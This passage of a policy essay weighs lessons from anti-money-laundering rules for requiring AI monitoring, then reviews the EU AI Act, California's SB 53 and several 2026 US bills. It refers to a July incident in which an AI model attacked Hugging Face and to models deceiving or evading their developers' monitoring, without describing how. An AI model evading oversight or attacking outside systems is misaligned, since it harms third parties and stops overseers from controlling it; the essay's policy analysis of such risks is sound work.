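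The results of anti-money-laundering rules look poor. Ronald Pol estimates in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the rules deprive criminals of less than 0.1% of their money, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times as much as the authorities recover.

Both halves of this comparison are open to dispute. Europol estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits, more than ten times Pol's worldwide percentage. Nobody knows criminals' income very accurately. Estimates of total compliance costs often come from surveys by companies that sell compliance software. The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks' costs for 2018 and found that compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act took less than 1% of operating expenses at each of the three largest and about 2% at each of the three smallest.

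The amount recovered is also a poor measure of success. It leaves out crimes the rules deterred and cases in which bank records helped convict somebody but no money was recovered. Like the Secret Service figures Stigler discussed, Pol's ratio can't show how much more crime there would be if banks spent a little less.

There is better evidence that the rules produce too many reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 financial institutions and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The economist Előd Takáts offered an explanation in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). If a bank can be fined for failing to report a crime but a needless report costs it little, it reports too much, and the authorities have trouble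 finding the serious cases. An AI law that punished developers only for missing misconduct would give them the same incentive.

The rules did clearly expose one kind of failure: a bank leaving most of its transaction volume unmonitored, which an investigator can see without estimating a detection rate. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the US Department of Justice, it had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring for more than six years. It had also kept its compliance budget flat while its profits and risks grew.

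This suggests a fairly simple rule requiring some monitoring of every AI agent that can reach sensitive systems. OpenAI adopted a similar policy for its most capable models after the July attack. A coverage rule can't ensure that the monitors are effective, so it would work best alongside planted attacks to test them.

### What current law and the new bills require

The EU AI Act sets no minimum share of compute or money for monitoring. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and that developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. This could leave out some of the internal work where monitoring matters most, including evaluations like the one in which the Hugging Face attack began.

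California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that these frameworks must cover independent assessments, internal governance and incident response, and that developers must update them every year. The frameworks must also address the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, but the developer chooses how much monitoring to do.

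Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and doesn't mention a required monitoring share in any of the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the amount of oversight. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could perhaps use this power to set a number, such as the fraction of agents' work that people must review, though a rule about people would not necessarily cover AI monitors. The bill would also place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended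 actions that their models take against third parties, so developers would have to pay for the kind of harm that Hugging Face suffered. The proposal also includes civil penalties and would set a minimum that states could exceed, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to verify the model's safety. Its sponsor had earlier argued for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). These monitors would watch the company as a whole rather than read each agent's transcripts. Approval before release would not necessarily have prevented the July attack, which mostly involved a model that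 OpenAI never planned to release.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, and Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version has no binding federal safety standards. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how a result rule might look in law. Under that text, licensed verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's risk monitoring and other safeguards achieved an acceptable level of safety. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares this kind of verification to a crash test. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

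The July text's definition of "acceptable" is seriously flawed as a guide to monitoring because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits and $2 billion of expected harm, and another $100 million of monitoring would halve that harm. The extra monitoring would prevent ten times what it costs, but the developer could meet the definition without it. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, which leaves out many smaller break-ins.

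The penalties might also be too small. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. A developer that spent $10 million a day on agent compute could save $2 million a day by dropping monitoring that added 20% to that cost, so the maximum daily fine for a single violation would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

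The July text did count it as a critical safety incident when a model deceived its developer's monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm followed. An earlier federal draft had left such deception out of its definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that the deadline for reporting incidents also fell from 15 days to 72 hours. Fast reporting helps only if the developer notices the incident, and a developer with poor monitoring will notice and report fewer incidents.

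A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask developers to estimate how much AI-driven development happens without human review. The bill's summary includes no minimum share for monitoring.

Companies may have to act before Congress does. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would have until mid-2028 to comply with those provisions. But the government's emergency power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.
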